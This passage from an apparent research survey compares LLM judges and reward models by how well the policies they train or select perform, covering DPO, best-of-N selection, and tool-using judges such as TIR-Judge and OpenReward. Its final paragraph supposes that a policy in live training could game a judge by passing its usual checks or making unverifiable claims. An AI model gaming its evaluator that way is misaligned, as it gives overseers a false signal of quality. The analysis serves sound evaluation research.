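The most accurate judge trained the best policy on both measures, but by a small margin. The judges' accuracy spans 14 points, while the policies are within 1.6 points of one another on instruction following and 0.8 on mathematics. DeepSeek-GRM, the least accurate judge, trained a better instruction follower than RubricRM, which scores almost ten points higher on the benchmarks. For instruction following, using any of the five judges mattered far more than which one was used. In mathematics, DPO raised the average by only 0.6 to 1.4 points, so the choice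 of judge mattered about as much as using one at all.

The way the pairs were built probably explains much of this. Even a mediocre judge will usually rank the best of five answers above the worst, because reversing them would take several mistakes in the same direction. The policy also didn't write any of the answers, so it couldn't drift toward answers that a judge overrates. We therefore can't infer much from these results about how well the same judges would work in online training, where the creative-writing policies had problems.

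The judges differed more when they had to choose a single answer. In best-of-10 selection from existing answers to the MATH problems, Mix-GRM chose a correct answer 43.2% of the time, compared with 37.7% for RM-R1 and 35.2% for FARE. In this task, ranking one wrong answer above the correct ones is enough to get a problem wrong. FARE did worse than RM-R1 despite its higher average accuracy on the benchmarks, so an average over chat, safety and mathematics was a poor guide to performance on this task.

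### Tool-using judges in selection and data filtering

Xu and colleagues tested TIR-Judge, the judge that runs Python code, by having it choose among sampled answers from several policies. The tasks came from the 2024 and 2025 AIME mathematics competitions, BigCodeBench (programming tasks that involve many different functions) and IFEval (instruction-following tasks that a program can check). They compared TIR-Judge with majority voting, which picks the most common final answer, and with RRM, a judge that reasons only in text.

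TIR-Judge did better than both. On the harder tasks, BigCodeBench and AIME, its selections were 3.9 to 6.7 points more accurate than RRM's. The more useful judge here also had higher static accuracy. On PPE, the 8-billion-parameter TIR-Judge-Zero scored 94.0% on mathematics and 68.8% on programming, against 88.0% and 61.2% for the 7-billion-parameter RRM.

The sizes of the gains match less well. The static gap between those two judges was widest on checkable instructions, at 80.8% to 53.6%, but the selection gains were largest elsewhere. This may be because policies already follow most IFEval instructions, so their sampled answers seldom include both right and wrong ones, and a judge can only improve selection when they do.

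This comparison doesn't isolate the value of running code, because RRM learned from about 420,000 examples and TIR-Judge from 26,000, with different training recipes. Xu and colleagues trained a text-only version of TIR-Judge on the same data, but they used it to compare static accuracy. Running the selection test with that version would show how much of the 3.9 to 6.7 point difference comes from the tool.

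Hu and colleagues used OpenReward, the judge that searches for evidence, to choose the best of several long answers a policy had written. They also used it to select training data by comparing sampled attempts at a task and keeping the better ones. They report that both uses led to consistent improvements, and that models trained on OpenReward's selections did significantly better than models trained on data filtered by existing reward models. The second use changes a policy's weights, but OpenReward only filters the training data and does not score each new answer as the policy learns.

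Neither test lets a policy adapt to the judge during training. Selecting among a few answers can expose a judge's errors, since an overrated answer may win, but the policy doesn't learn to write more answers like it. In live training, tools might make some errors harder to exploit, because a program's count of the letter O doesn't depend on how well the text reads. But the judge still chooses what to count, and a policy could learn to pass the usual checks while neglecting everything else. If the judge searches, a policy could similarly learn to make claims that the judge's sources neither confirm nor contradict. Xu and colleagues list policy training with TIR-Judge as future work.
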